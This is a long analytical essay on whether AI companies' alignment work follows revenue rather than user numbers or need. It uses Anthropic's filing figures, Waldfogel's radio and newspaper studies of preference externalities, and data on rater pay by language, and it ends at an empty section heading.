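# Commercial incentives and the users left out of AI model alignment

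## How assistants are aligned, and why users and revenue differ

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. Each runs on a language model, a system that has learned statistical patterns from a very large amount of text. Alignment is the work of getting such a model to behave as people want, for example by interpreting requests as the user meant them and refusing to help with a poisoning. People want different things, so the companies that align models have to choose whose preferences to collect and which groups to check the results for.

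The companies that align AI assistants also need revenue, and some users bring in far more than others. A software firm may spend millions of dollars a year on a model, while a student on a free plan spends nothing. If companies focus alignment work on the users who bring in the most revenue, the people at risk of being left out are preference minorities, meaning groups who want different things from most customers. Such a group can include hundreds of millions of people who share a language or religion but are still a minority among paying customers.

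### From raw text to a released assistant

Developers build an assistant in stages, starting with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of web pages, books and computer code. The model gains grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning ability, but it is not yet an assistant. If given a question about hiccups, it may continue with four more questions about hiccups, because web pages often look like that. At this stage, the company chooses which sources to gather, what to filter out and how heavily to sample each language, but it can only choose among texts that exist. A low-resource language, meaning one with little digital text, speech or test material, therefore starts at a disadvantage even if it has millions of speakers, and sales priorities did not cause that disadvantage.

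Post-training comes after pretraining and shapes how the model behaves as an assistant. It usually starts with demonstrations, which are good answers that people write to sample requests for the model to imitate. The company then collects preference data. For example, a user might ask how to tell an employer about a pregnancy. The model drafts two answers, one recommending a frank talk with the boss and the other suggesting a word with a senior relative at the firm first. A paid reviewer, following the company's written guidelines, picks the better one, and that choice depends a good deal on where the reviewer grew up. The company hires the reviewers, writes the guidelines and selects the requests, and it repeats this process many thousands of times.

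Reviewers cannot read every answer that a model produces in training, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers based on the reviewers' recorded choices. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the assistant then responds to many requests, and the training adjusts it towards answers that the reward model scores highly. The mathematics of this step can itself reduce the influence of small groups. Companies also use other models to judge some answers against a list of written principles, and for programming tasks they can check whether the code runs. In those cases, the opinions that count are those of the people who wrote the principles or chose the tasks.

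*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) contrasts two traditions: economists focus on inferring what people want from their choices, while engineers typically take the objective as given and look for the best way to achieve it. RLHF involves both tasks. Training the reward model means inferring preferences from reviewers' choices, and the reinforcement learning that follows optimizes the assistant for the reward model's score. If all the reviewers were young graduates from two countries, the second step will not correct for that.

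Before release, staff and outside testers check whether the model can do arithmetic, whether it flatters users, and whether it will explain how to make a nerve agent. They find only the faults they test for, in the languages they test in. If the model does badly, the company gives it more post-training, so the choice of tests also affects what the company spends money on next. The company also decides which countries to release the model in, what to charge, and which safeguards to run alongside it. After release, it can train the next version on complaints and thumbs-up ratings, which come mostly from the people who use the product most.

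A company decides whom to serve at every stage, but it has more choice at some stages than at others. It cannot train on a large collection of Hausa web pages that nobody has written, but it can hire two hundred Hausa speakers to compare answers, or pay a few of them to translate a safety test. Post-training and evaluation are therefore better places to look for commercial motives, because the company could usually have paid for what is missing there.

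### Three ways of being left out

An imaginary nurse in northern Nigeria writes to an assistant in Hausa to ask what dose of a drug to give a child. The assistant mixes up the units or answers in stilted, half-English prose. This is a failure of quality, because the assistant works less well for this nurse than for one in Leeds.

In a safety failure, the assistant may answer fluently, but the protective behaviour that the company trained and tested in its main languages does not carry over to another language. For example, a nurse might paste in a patient's message that contains a local Hausa idiom for wanting to die. The assistant would have recognised the equivalent phrase in English and suggested urgent help, but in Hausa it comments on the grammar. Similarly, it might refuse to explain in English how to adulterate medicines, but explain it in Hausa.

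The assistant can also be accurate and careful but express values the nurse doesn't share. The nurse asks whether to take a better job in another city or stay near ageing parents, and the assistant treats the choice as a matter of personal fulfilment and the parents as a logistical problem. This advice reflects the values of a particular sort of person, and the nurse may know few people like that.

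These failures can occur separately. A devout English speaker in Texas may get excellent quality and full protection but find the assistant's moral outlook alien. Commercial incentives also affect each failure differently. Users notice poor quality and can leave, so a company loses revenue in proportion to what they were paying. They often don't notice weak safety until something has gone wrong, and the cost to the company then depends on press coverage and lawsuits as much as on subscriptions. Values are harder still because groups can want conflicting things. Improving an assistant's Hausa takes nothing from English speakers except the money spent on it, but changing what it tells everyone about divorce will please some customers and annoy others. A company concerned with revenue will care which of them pay more.

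### Headcount weight and revenue weight

Two measures keep the argument honest. A group's headcount weight is its share of all users. Its revenue weight is its share of the revenue that all users bring in:

revenue weight = (users in the group × revenue per user in the group) ÷ (total revenue from all groups)

Suppose an assistant has 100 million users in two groups. All 10 million people in group A pay $20 a month, which brings in $200 million. One in forty of the 90 million people in group B pays the same $20 and the rest use the free version, so the group brings in $45 million. Group B therefore makes up 90% of users but provides about 18% of the $245 million in monthly revenue. If the company collected preference data in proportion to users, 90% of the judgements would come from people like those in group B, compared with about 18% if it collected the data in proportion to revenue.

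Revenue weight is only a rough guide to what a profit-seeking company would do. Such a company decides where to spend based on what the next dollar will earn. Spending more on a group that already pays well and has nowhere else to go may earn nothing further, while a group that pays little today may pay more later. Revenue weight still captures most of what matters for the argument about incentives, because a company that neglects a group can hardly lose more than that group pays or might later pay.

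### Who pays for Claude

Anthropic is the best source on real revenue weights because it filed publicly on October 26, 2026 to sell shares on the Nasdaq. *Exclusive-Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (Wang, 2026) reports that OpenAI had by then filed only confidentially, in June. Anthropic has grown so fast that old figures are misleading. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) gives its revenue as $41 million in 2023 and $4.585 billion in 2025. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), citing an amended filing, reports revenue of $16.956 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

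*Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (Eastmoney, 2026), a one-paragraph newswire item on a Chinese financial site, reports that about a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, less than 20% from subscriptions, and about 47% through distribution partners such as Amazon and Google. The item is dated September 30, almost four weeks before the public filing, so it must be based on the earlier confidential draft. *Leaked Anthropic IPO filing reveals $8B operating loss, rapid revenue growth* (Deutscher, 2026) describes how Anthropic prepared that draft in June and the press obtained it.

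Two of the three shares fit what Anthropic has since disclosed about the first half of 2026. Nearly half of its revenue in that period came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026). Metered use made up 80% of revenue, according to *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026), which leaves about a fifth for subscriptions. Because these figures cover a later period, they make the 2025 shares plausible but don't confirm them. The one-third share from abroad is the least certain. Even if it is exact, it combines Japan and Germany with Nigeria, and the other two thirds would come from the United States, which has about 4% of the world's people.

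The large share of revenue that passes through distributors matters for alignment as well as accounting. When a bank rents Claude through Amazon's cloud and builds a helpdesk on it, Anthropic's customer is the bank. The account holder who types a question may not know which model replies. Anthropic learns of that person's difficulties only if the bank notices and reports them, and the bank may have less reason to do so for unprofitable account holders.

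Revenue is also concentrated among large customers. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a market-research profile that draws on the amended filing, reports more than 11,900 customers who each brought in at least $100,000 over the twelve months to September 2026. Together, these 0.03% of customers supplied $26.1 billion, or 74% of the total. About 40 million smaller customers supplied the other 26%. That works out to an average of roughly $2.2 million a year for a large customer and $230 for a small one, which is close to the price of a year's individual subscription at $20 a month.

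That comparison exaggerates the gap between people, because a customer may be an individual or a corporation. Deloitte alone has made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees, according to Sacra. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that each person who uses the Claude Enterprise plan for something other than coding brings in under $75 a month on average. That is less than $900 a year, about four times what the average small customer brings in. So an office worker at a big firm has a larger revenue weight than a private subscriber, but nowhere near ten thousand times larger. Much of the remaining difference must come from the number of people inside each corporate account and from coding and automated work. An agent, a model that carries out a long task by itself, may run hundreds of times while it reads and repairs a program. Sacra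 points out that spending can grow faster than the number of users in this way.

Weighting by revenue therefore counts some things that are hardly people's wants. It also counts customers who break a company's rules. Fried reports that Anthropic estimated such customers brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Some outside experts suspect that many of them were querying Claude in bulk to train their own models.

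Revenue growth comes from much the same kinds of customers as existing revenue. When Anthropic announced a $30 billion funding round in February 2026, it attributed its growth to its position with "enterprises and developers". Its net revenue retention was about 900% in September, according to Rijo, meaning that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as they had a year earlier. They also have room to spend more, since half of the Fortune 500 pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, but Fried notes that these payments made up less than 0.1% of those companies' expenses in the third quarter. An executive who considered only growth prospects would still have strong reasons to attend to large American firms.

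However, Anthropic's revenue has become less concentrated among its largest customers. Wang reported that two customers supplied nearly a quarter of it in 2025. In the first nine months of 2026, the five largest together supplied about the same share. This shifts some influence to other paying customers but does little for people who pay nothing.

### What a non-paying user is worth

Claude is not representative of the world's chatbots. Sacra puts ChatGPT at more than a billion weekly users and the Gemini app at more than a billion monthly users in August 2026. The two numbers are not directly comparable, since someone who opens an app once a month counts as a monthly user but usually not as a weekly one. Both far exceed Anthropic's 40 million smaller customers. Anthropic, which has the most detailed public accounts, has concentrated on businesses, while the companies with far more ordinary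 users say less about who pays.

A company can earn money from people who do not buy its standard plan by selling them a cheaper one, with lower limits or a weaker model, or by showing them advertisements. OpenAI has done both. Sacra reports that it began testing advertisements in ChatGPT's free version and in Go, its low-priced plan. Anthropic responded with a Super Bowl television campaign promising to keep Claude free of advertising. Anthropic's revenue comes from metered use and subscriptions, and Rijo found no advertising product in the prospectus.

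The invented assistant shows how much these measures can change. Suppose one in ten members of group B buys a new plan at $5 a month, while those who paid $20 keep paying it. The group's revenue doubles to $90 million. If advertisements also bring in an average of 50 cents a month for each member of group B, they add another $45 million. The last column of the table subtracts 40 cents a month for each user in both groups to cover the cost of the computing time needed to answer them.

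| How group B brings in money | Monthly revenue from B | B's revenue weight | B's share after serving costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One member in forty pays $20 | $45 million | 18% | 4% |
| One in ten also buys a $5 plan | $90 million | 31% | 22% |
| Advertising is added | $135 million | 40% | 34% |

With a cheap plan and advertising, group B goes from being commercially negligible to providing a third of revenue after serving costs, although it makes up 90% of users throughout. On these numbers, the business model matters more to group B than any plausible growth in its membership would.

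Advertising gives a company a reason to serve people who do not pay for its assistant, but only in proportion to what they spend on other things. Advertisers pay for the purchases an ad might bring about, so a student in Stockholm is worth more to them than a student in Kano, and a surgeon is worth more than either. Advertising also rewards the company for the time users spend in the app, whether or not the answers help them.

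Free users are valuable to a company even while they pay it nothing. Some later subscribe or ask an employer to. Their ratings and conversations can help train the next model, where the company's terms allow it. Google can build Gemini into its search engine, its browser and Android phones, as Sacra notes, and a person who stays with those products for the free assistant keeps seeing the ads Google already sells. A calculation of Google's incentives should therefore give these users more than zero weight.

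### The hypothesis, and what outsiders can observe

The claim to test is that a company's alignment spending follows revenue weight more closely than headcount weight or need. Need means how often the present assistant fails a group and how much harm those failures do. If the claim is true, then in the invented case, before the cheap plan and the advertising, group B should receive about 18% of the alignment spending directed at particular groups. A share near 90% would be evidence against the claim, as would a finding that, among groups with equal revenue, the worst served receive the most spending.

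The hypothesis covers only alignment work "directed at particular groups," such as using reviewers from a given country, testing in a given dialect, or fixing problems that a given group complains about. Much alignment work has no particular beneficiary. For example, training a model to admit its mistakes in English may also make it more candid in Tamil, and no one could say what share of the cost belongs to Tamil speakers.

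One reason to expect this to hold is that Anthropic's large customers can cut their spending at short notice, while a free user who gives up in frustration takes away almost no revenue. Franzen reported that much of the company's revenue comes without long-term commitments. Sacra gives the example of Spellbook, which sells a contract-review product and moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic entered the same market with Claude for Legal. Spellbook moved because of competition rather than the model's behaviour, but the case shows how quickly business revenue can move.

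There are also reasons to doubt that revenue alone decides whom companies serve. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, with a duty to balance its stockholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and "the best interests of those materially affected by our conduct". A trust whose members are meant to have no financial stake can elect a majority of the directors. These arrangements permit a board to spend money on people who bring in none, but don't specify how much to spend or on whom. Researchers at AI companies may also care about neglected groups for their own reasons, and managers may fear a scandal even in a market that earns them little.

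There is no direct evidence on this question because no laboratory publishes its alignment budget by user group. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026, as Franzen summarises them, show $8.95 billion for computing and infrastructure, $3.15 billion for personnel and $3.17 billion for sales, marketing and partnerships. The computing figure can include training, safety testing and answering customers' questions, so it doesn't show how much was spent on alignment. The available revenue data separate the United States from everywhere else, but don't break revenue down by language, disability or religion.

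Anyone with an account can test a finished assistant by asking it the same question in forty languages and comparing the answers for quality, safety and values. These tests are a good measure of how much each group needs better service, but they provide little evidence of the cause, because groups that bring in little revenue also tend to have little text online. Poor answers in Hausa could come from a company that ignored Hausa speakers or from one that tried hard with little text.

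Comparisons over time can separate the effect of revenue from the effect of scarce text. The amount of text in a language changes slowly, but revenue per user can jump within months when a company introduces a cheap plan or starts to sell advertising. If quality then improves faster for the newly profitable users than for speakers of similar languages elsewhere, scarce text cannot explain the difference. India is an obvious place to try this because it has a great many users and low revenue per user. However, a company may introduce a plan in a country because its product has just become good there, which would confound the comparison.

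The other source is what companies publish about their own choices. Research papers sometimes describe the reviewers who supplied preference data, and system cards for new models list tests and sometimes their languages. Price lists and launch dates show which markets a company chose to enter first. These records are incomplete, and a company may have run tests it never reported, but they are more direct evidence of a company's decisions than language test scores. A few hundred safety questions in Hausa require translators and a few weeks' work, and they cost the same whether ten thousand or fifty million people will use the result.

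## Fixed costs and groups too small or poor to serve

Economists call an expense like that a fixed cost. Fixed costs can lead a company to leave people out without disliking them, or even thinking about them much.

Suppose a company is deciding whether to tune its assistant for a particular language. It would have to hire speakers to compare answers, write tests and fix the faults that the tests reveal. If it does nothing, speakers of the language can still use the ordinary assistant. If it does the work, some of them will subscribe, stay longer or see more advertisements. The work pays for itself only if

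number of users × extra margin per user > fixed cost

Margin is the revenue from a user minus the cost of answering their questions. Only extra margin counts, so a user who would have subscribed anyway adds nothing, however much they pay.

Suppose two languages have 10 million users each, and tuning a model for either costs $5 million. Speakers of the first are well off, and tuning would add an average of $5 of margin per user, or $50 million in all. Speakers of the second mostly use the free plan, and tuning would add 25 cents per user, or $2.5 million. That is half the cost of tuning, so the company tunes only for the first language.

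A language with 10 million users covers a fixed cost of $5 million if each user brings in 50 cents. At 25 cents a user, it would need 20 million users, and at $5, only one million. A group can therefore miss out because it is small or because it is poor, though a small group can still cover the cost if each user brings in enough revenue.

Poor users are also more likely to be served if they share a language with people who have money. If 600,000 speakers of the second language moved to a rich country and brought in $5 each, the total would rise to $5.35 million. The company would then tune the assistant, and the 9.4 million who stayed at home would benefit too. A Portuguese speaker in Mozambique shares a language with paying customers in Brazil and Portugal, but a speaker of Makhuwa, a large language of northern Mozambique, shares one with few such customers.

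The economist Michael Spence analysed in 1976 how fixed costs affect which products a market offers. Joel Waldfogel later measured the effect in American media and named it a preference externality, meaning that other consumers' tastes affect which products are available to you. His 2007 book, *The Tyranny of the Market*, presented the idea to general readers. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's online magazine, explains that the effect becomes a problem when fixed costs are substantial and tastes differ between groups. Without fixed costs, a firm could afford to serve a group of ten, and it would not matter which group you belonged to if everyone wanted the same product.

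### When leaving a group out is wasteful

Whether society loses when a company skips the second language depends on how much the tuning is worth to the speakers, which can be far more than the company could collect from them. Dixit and Stiglitz, in *Monopolistic Competition and Optimum Product Diversity* (1977), state the usual test, which is that a product is worth making for society if its revenue plus its consumer surplus would cover its costs. Consumer surplus is what a product is worth to its buyers minus what they pay for it.

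Suppose each of the 10 million speakers would pay up to $2 for the tuning. It would be worth $20 million in total, four times its cost, but the company would decline because it would receive only $2.5 million. The company would do the work if it could charge each person what the tuning was worth to them. But it doesn't know those amounts, many of the speakers have no bank card, and advertisers pay for likely purchases rather than useful answers. Excluding the speakers is inefficient because, with some way to organise it, they could pay the whole $5 million between them and still be $15 million better off.

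If the tuning is worth only 30 cents to each speaker, its total value is $3 million, and skipping the language is efficient. A donor with $5 million to spend on these people would do more for them by giving them 50 cents each. Waldfogel (1999) accepts this point in *Preference Externalities*, noting that it "may well be optimal" for small groups to have fewer options.

Efficiency in this sense can still be unfair, because what people would pay depends on how much money they have. A farmer who can spare only 30 cents for advice about a sick child may need it more than a consultant who would pay $20 for help with a slide deck. The test also depends on people knowing what they are missing. Users often don't notice weak safety until something goes wrong, so willingness to pay probably understates what safety work is worth.

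### Evidence from radio and newspapers

Radio is well suited to studying preference externalities because nearly all of a station's costs are fixed. One more listener costs the station nothing, and Waldfogel compares this with the cost of developing software. His working paper examined 246 American radio markets in 1997, with nearly 6,000 stations. The journal version, *Preference Externalities* (Waldfogel, 2003), covers 247 markets.

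Black and white Americans listened to very different radio stations. In the markets with listening figures by race, the formats that Waldfogel classed as Black-targeted attracted 61% of Black listeners and about 3% of white listeners. Waldfogel also tested whether people listened more when their city had more people like them. In an average quarter of an hour, 17.9% of Black residents listened for at least five minutes. An extra million Black residents raised this share by about three percentage points, while an extra million white residents had no significant effect on it. Larger Black populations probably increased listening by supporting more stations. Cities had about seven more Black-targeted stations for each extra million Black residents.

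Each additional million white residents in a market was associated with slightly fewer Black-targeted stations. This could be because regulators license a limited number of frequencies and stations for white listeners had taken all the available ones. To check that possibility, Waldfogel repeated the analysis on the 60 markets with fewer than 750,000 people and got much the same results.

Total radio listening is a poor measure of how well stations suited people. In markets with no Black-targeted station, 17.3% of Black residents were listening in an average quarter-hour, compared with 18.3% in markets with four or more. Most would-be listeners without a station aimed at them made do with stations aimed at somebody else. For the same reason, heavy use of an AI assistant in a neglected language would be weak evidence that it serves its speakers well.

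A group can also lose a product because of other people's tastes. Waldfogel gives the example of a town where a fruit seller needs ten customers to stay in business. Five residents eat only apples, and another five prefer bananas but will settle for apples, so an apple seller can survive. Then five people who eat only bananas move in. The flexible residents switch to a new banana seller, who now has ten customers, and the apple seller closes. The apple eaters are left with nothing to buy, even though the newcomers do not outnumber them.

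Daily newspapers are one example. A typical American city has many radio stations but only one major paper, so its editors have to choose which readers to please. According to Knowledge at Wharton, Black residents were more likely to read the paper in cities with more Black residents, and less likely to subscribe in cities with more white residents, where the paper leaned towards white readers' tastes. The research covered 269 metropolitan areas. Publishers do not record circulation by race, so the researchers inferred it by comparing sales across postcodes with different racial make-up. They estimated that each extra million white residents was associated with about three to six fewer copies a day per 100 Black residents. They also found that papers in areas with a larger Black share of the population assigned more of their reporters to sport, entertainment and lifestyle, which is consistent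 with editors tailoring the paper to local readers.

Both studies compare cities at a single point in time, so some unmeasured difference between cities could explain part of the results. Still, that difference would have to raise Black listening where there were more Black residents but not where there were more white residents. The radio study's main lesson for alignment is that firms can serve groups unequally even when they are, in Waldfogel's words, "rational and entirely non-discriminatory".

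### Does less variety mean bias?

A small group could have fewer stations even without bias. A station costs about the same to run whoever it is for, and one aimed at a small group reaches fewer people, so a planner who cared equally about everyone would also give the small group less choice. Berry, Eizenberg and Waldfogel (2014) acknowledge in *Fixed Costs and the Product Market Treatment of Preference Minorities* that a count of stations therefore cannot establish bias. They propose looking instead at how many new listeners the last station brings in for each group.

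Their example has two groups, of 1,000 and 500 people, who listen only to stations aimed at their own group. The first station for a group attracts a quarter of its members, the second a further eighth, the third a further sixteenth, and so on. Each station costs $100 to run and earns $1 per listener, and stations aimed at the same group share its listeners equally.

| Stations for the group | Listeners among 1,000 | Revenue per station | Listeners among 500 | Revenue per station |
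|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | $250 | 125 | $125 |
| 2 | 375 | $188 | 188 | $94 |
| 3 | 438 | $146 | 219 | $73 |
| 4 | 469 | $117 | 234 | $59 |
| 5 | 484 | $97 | 242 | $48 |

New stations open as long as they can cover their costs, so the large group gets four and the small group gets one. The large group's fourth station brings only 31 new people to radio, but it covers its costs because it also takes 86 listeners from the other three. A second station for the small group would bring in 63 new people, but it would earn $94, which is too little to cover its costs, so it never opens. Replacing the large group's fourth station with a second for the small group would cost nothing extra and would add twice as many listeners as it lost. A planner who preferred the existing arrangement would have to value a listener in the large group at least twice as highly as one in the small group.

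The underlying problem is that a firm gains by taking customers from rivals, but the switch itself doesn't benefit society. Mankiw and Whinston's *Free entry and social inefficiency* had already shown that this can lead too many firms to enter a market. Berry and colleagues add that the waste is greatest where there are already many products, usually in the part of the market that serves the larger group. The same could happen with assistants if five companies each paid to tune for Japanese and none paid to tune for Hausa, though competition has other effects too.

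Berry and colleagues applied this reasoning to 127 American radio markets in 2005. They estimated how many Black and white listeners one more station of each kind would attract. They then inferred what stations cost to run, assuming that existing stations were covering their costs and that one more would not have. From these estimates, they calculated that a planner would choose the stations that actually existed only if the planner valued a white listener two to three times as much as a Black one. In a similar analysis of 83 markets, the ratio for non-Hispanic to Hispanic listeners was 1.5 to 2.

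These estimates depend partly on what advertisers paid. Earlier research had found that stations aimed at minorities earned about 25% less per listener, so Berry and colleagues assumed that a Black listener brought in roughly 65% as much as a white one, which produced ratios of 2.1 to 2.9. When they assumed equal advertising prices, the ratios fell to between 1.5 and 1.9, and the difference was no longer statistically significant in their preferred version of the model. The evidence is therefore stronger for groups that are both small and less valuable to advertisers than for groups that are only small. The people most at risk of being left out by AI companies usually belong to groups that are both.

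The size of the bias also depends on how much people use products meant for others. About half of Hispanic listening went to stations that were not aimed at Hispanic listeners, while only about a quarter of Black listening went to white-targeted stations. White listeners also sometimes chose Black-targeted stations, but almost no non-Hispanic listeners chose Spanish-language ones. When Berry and colleagues recalculated the racial comparison using the Hispanic pattern, the bias reversed, and the planner appeared to value Black listeners 30% more than white ones. In theory, fixed costs favour the majority when each group uses only its own products, prices are equal and the groups value variety equally, but this is not always the case, so the bias in a real market has to be measured.

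### How well the argument fits AI

AI users want different things, most obviously different languages, but speakers of the same language also disagree. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho (2026) analysed PRISM, a dataset of people's stated preferences about AI, and found that people disagreed about how strict an assistant's guardrails should be and how human it should seem.

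Tuning an assistant for another language is rather like opening a radio station, and the main danger is that nobody does the work. The assistant's default moral outlook, which everyone gets, is closer to a city's only newspaper, so a group can end up worse off because companies gained more business from other people.

The condition about fixed costs is harder to assess, because some alignment costs recur with every group and others do not. Recruiting raters, the people who compare answers, is mostly a separate cost for each group, since a rater in Brazil cannot stand in for one in India. *CARE* (2025), a project on cultural awareness, needed native speakers of Chinese, Arabic and Japanese and paid them $18 an hour. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a dataset that drew on 3,603 people in five countries, half of whom made 67 comparisons or fewer. *compar:IA*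 (2026) describes the French government's platform for collecting votes on chatbot answers, which has a target of tens of thousands of prompts and votes for each new language. But the platform's software can be reused for any language, so that part of the cost is shared.

None of this is very expensive. The annotators for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a set of reward models, spent at most five minutes on each comparison, at an estimated cost of 10 to 70 cents. If a company collected 50,000 comparisons in a new language, at *CARE*'s wage and five minutes each, it would spend $75,000. It would recover that from 300,000 users at 25 cents of extra margin each.

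Test questions can be cheaper still. Native speakers who supplied questions for *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a multilingual test, could earn 50 to 70 cents for each one, so 2,000 questions would cost up to $1,400 before bonuses. However, many of those questions came from existing exams, and some contributors chose co-authorship of the paper over money. A company that wants new questions about suicide or poisons has to pay people to write them. It also has to pay someone qualified to check the answers, such as a Hausa-speaking paediatrician, whose time costs much more than 70 cents a question.

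Much of the expense of supporting a language lies in running a service. If raters and questions were the only costs, the invented figure of $5 million would be far too high, and fixed costs would be a weak excuse for neglecting any language with a few hundred thousand users. *How Should We Model the Probability of a Language?* (2026) argues that full support for even one more language on an online platform often requires coordinated work by policy, annotation, trust-and-safety and compliance teams, and that this can take much more effort than the technical work. It also points out that once a platform shows it can recognise a language, users may reasonably expect moderation and abuse detection in it, which gives the company a reason not to recognise the language.

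Some of these costs recur with each new model. A company can reuse its Hausa questions, but it has to run them again, have someone read the answers and fix whatever has broken. Staff time is also limited. A manager with engineers for three projects will choose the three with the highest returns, so a language project that would earn back twice its cost can still be passed over for a coding feature that would earn back ten times its cost. A group must therefore meet the serve-or-skip condition to be served for profit, but it may still have to wait.

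### What would weaken the argument

The argument is weaker when more of the work is shared. The clearest example is pretraining, since a company trains one large model for all its customers. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026), which studies how well models reason in different languages, estimates that doubling a model's size improves performance about as much as doubling the amount of text in a language four times. A company that builds a bigger model to win programmers' business may therefore help Marathi speakers more than it would by searching at length for Marathi text. This benefit is a form of cross-lingual transfer, or something close to it, and doesn't depend on the company having Marathi-speaking customers.

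Sharing one model across languages has its own costs, though. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports that when researchers expanded a model's training from 50 languages to 200, they needed about 1.9 times the original training budget to maintain average performance on the first 50, and 32 of those still got worse. Preventing a decline in any of them took about 2.3 times the original budget. The extra cost is small for each of the 150 added languages, but a company that earns its revenue from the first 50 has to decide whether the others are worth the expense. For a model that costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train, the extra compute would cost far more than anything the company might pay raters.

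Automation also lowers the cost of serving each group. In the *Skywork-Reward-V2* project, people verified fewer than 500,000 comparisons, and software curated tens of millions more. The human-verified comparisons were only a couple of percent of the data but produced most of the improvement, and adding 12 million uncurated comparisons did almost nothing. Automation therefore seems to reduce the human work without eliminating it, at least for now. Whether a company can skip that work in a new language depends on how well its models already judge answers in that language, and they are likely to judge worst in languages with little text.

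Cheaper tuning would help small groups much more than poor ones. If tuning for the second invented language cost $2 million instead of $5 million, the company would go ahead, because it expects $2.5 million in return. A small, wealthy group would be worth serving even at a much higher cost. But if a group adds no margin at all, the company will lose money on it at any fixed cost above zero.

A company may even lose money on poor users, because some languages cost more to serve. Models process text in tokens, fragments that are often shorter than a word, and computing costs rise with the number of tokens. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026) found that every non-English language it examined needed more tokens than English. Bengali needed 1.56 times as many with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and about 4.5 times as many with two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.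 Suppose a user brings in 60 cents a month in advertising and asks questions that would cost 40 cents to answer in English. At 1.56 times as many tokens, the same conversations in Bengali would cost 62 cents, so the company would lose money on every such user. Tuning the model better for Bengali speakers would attract more of these users and increase the loss. A company that charges by the token avoids this loss, but only by passing the higher cost on to its Bengali-speaking customers.

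There is also some evidence that the performance of commercial models depends less on a language's economic weight than the argument predicts. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) tested models in the European Union's official languages and some others, and compared their scores with each language's economic footprint, a measure of the national income associated with its speakers. All seven open-weight models tended to do better in languages with larger footprints, although the correlation was statistically significant for only two. The commercial systems showed no consistent trend. If revenue from each language had to cover the cost of its own tuning, one would expect Maltese to do badly in a commercial product. Shared training is a plausible reason why it may not. Another is that even the smallest of these languages belongs to a fairly rich country with plenty of official documents to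 train on. Hausa has more speakers than most of the languages in the comparison, but it lacks the support of a rich country and a large supply of official documents.

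## Whose judgements enter the preference data

AI companies get preference data from hired raters, paid experts, their own users, public comparison websites and other AI models. They rarely publish how much they take from each. The mix matters because a retired teacher in Jakarta may well use an assistant but is unlikely to be among the experts its maker pays.

### Hired raters

AI companies usually hire raters through a vendor. One of the largest is Outlier, a subsidiary of Scale AI, whose customers in March 2025 included Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*. The customer pays and decides which languages and kinds of request it needs. Most raters don't know who the customer is.

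Cunningham (2026), in *Teaching AI to think*, gives figures from the hiring platform Deel on more than 70,000 people who worked as AI trainers at the end of 2025. About 58% of them worked in the United States, 7.2% in India, 4.6% in the Philippines and 1.7% in Kenya. The American share is far above the country's 4% of world population and close to the two thirds of revenue that Anthropic seems to have earned in the United States that year. This fits the revenue hypothesis, but the support is limited because Deel's figures record where people work, not which languages they judge. The figures may also miss much of the lower-paid work. The news agency AFP reports that most data labellers, a broader group that includes people who tag images, live in low-wage countries.

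Job advertisements give some idea of pay by language. Outlier posts a separate page for each language, including *Fluent in Malay?*, *Fluent in Finnish?*, *Fluent in Dutch?* and *Fluent in Mandarin Chinese?*. It also advertises for English speakers in the United States. Another page, *Outsmart Artificial Intelligence with Your Human Brilliance*, is for English speakers anywhere to work on AI for blind and partially sighted people. The pages are undated.

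| Language | Where the rater lives | Advertised hourly pay |
|---|---|---|
| Finnish | Finland | up to $30 |
| Dutch | Netherlands | up to $30 |
| English | United States | $25 on average |
| Mandarin | United States, Canada or United Kingdom | up to $20 |
| English | anywhere | up to $15 |
| Malay | Malaysia | up to $11 |

These rates seem to follow local wages more than the importance of the language. Finnish has fewer than six million native speakers, but work in Finnish pays nearly three times as much as work in Malay, and English work pays less when the job is open worldwide. Non-commercial projects show a similar pattern. *GENDIS* (2026), a study of YouTube comments from India, Kenya and Nigeria, paid its annotators at institutional rates that vary by country. *CrossNews-UA* (2025), a grant-funded project on Ukrainian news, used Ukraine's minimum wage of $1.12 an hour as a guide for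 pay.

Low pay also makes a language cheaper to serve. At five minutes each, 50,000 comparisons would cost about $46,000 at the Malay rate and $125,000 at the Finnish one. The number of hours a company buys in each language would be a better measure of its priorities, but the advertisements don't include it and other evidence only hints at it. On December 5, 2026, AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026) listed 4,968 openings, 18% of them open to people anywhere in the world. An Indonesian annotator told AlgorithmWatch that there was no project available that month.

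Even the advertised rates are uncertain. AFP listed Malay among the Outlier jobs that paid $30 to $50 an hour, so the rate may have fallen or may vary by project. Many raters also earn less than advertised, because Outlier mostly doesn't pay for training and meetings. Counting that time, a language specialist in Portugal estimated their pay at about $4 an hour, and a worker in Germany at $7. AlgorithmWatch interviewed more than 50 workers at Outlier and its competitors, but these workers may not be typical, and Outlier did not answer AlgorithmWatch's specific questions. If these accounts are right, the work will tend to attract people who badly need flexible hours, such as the single parents and carers AlgorithmWatch describes.

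### Experts

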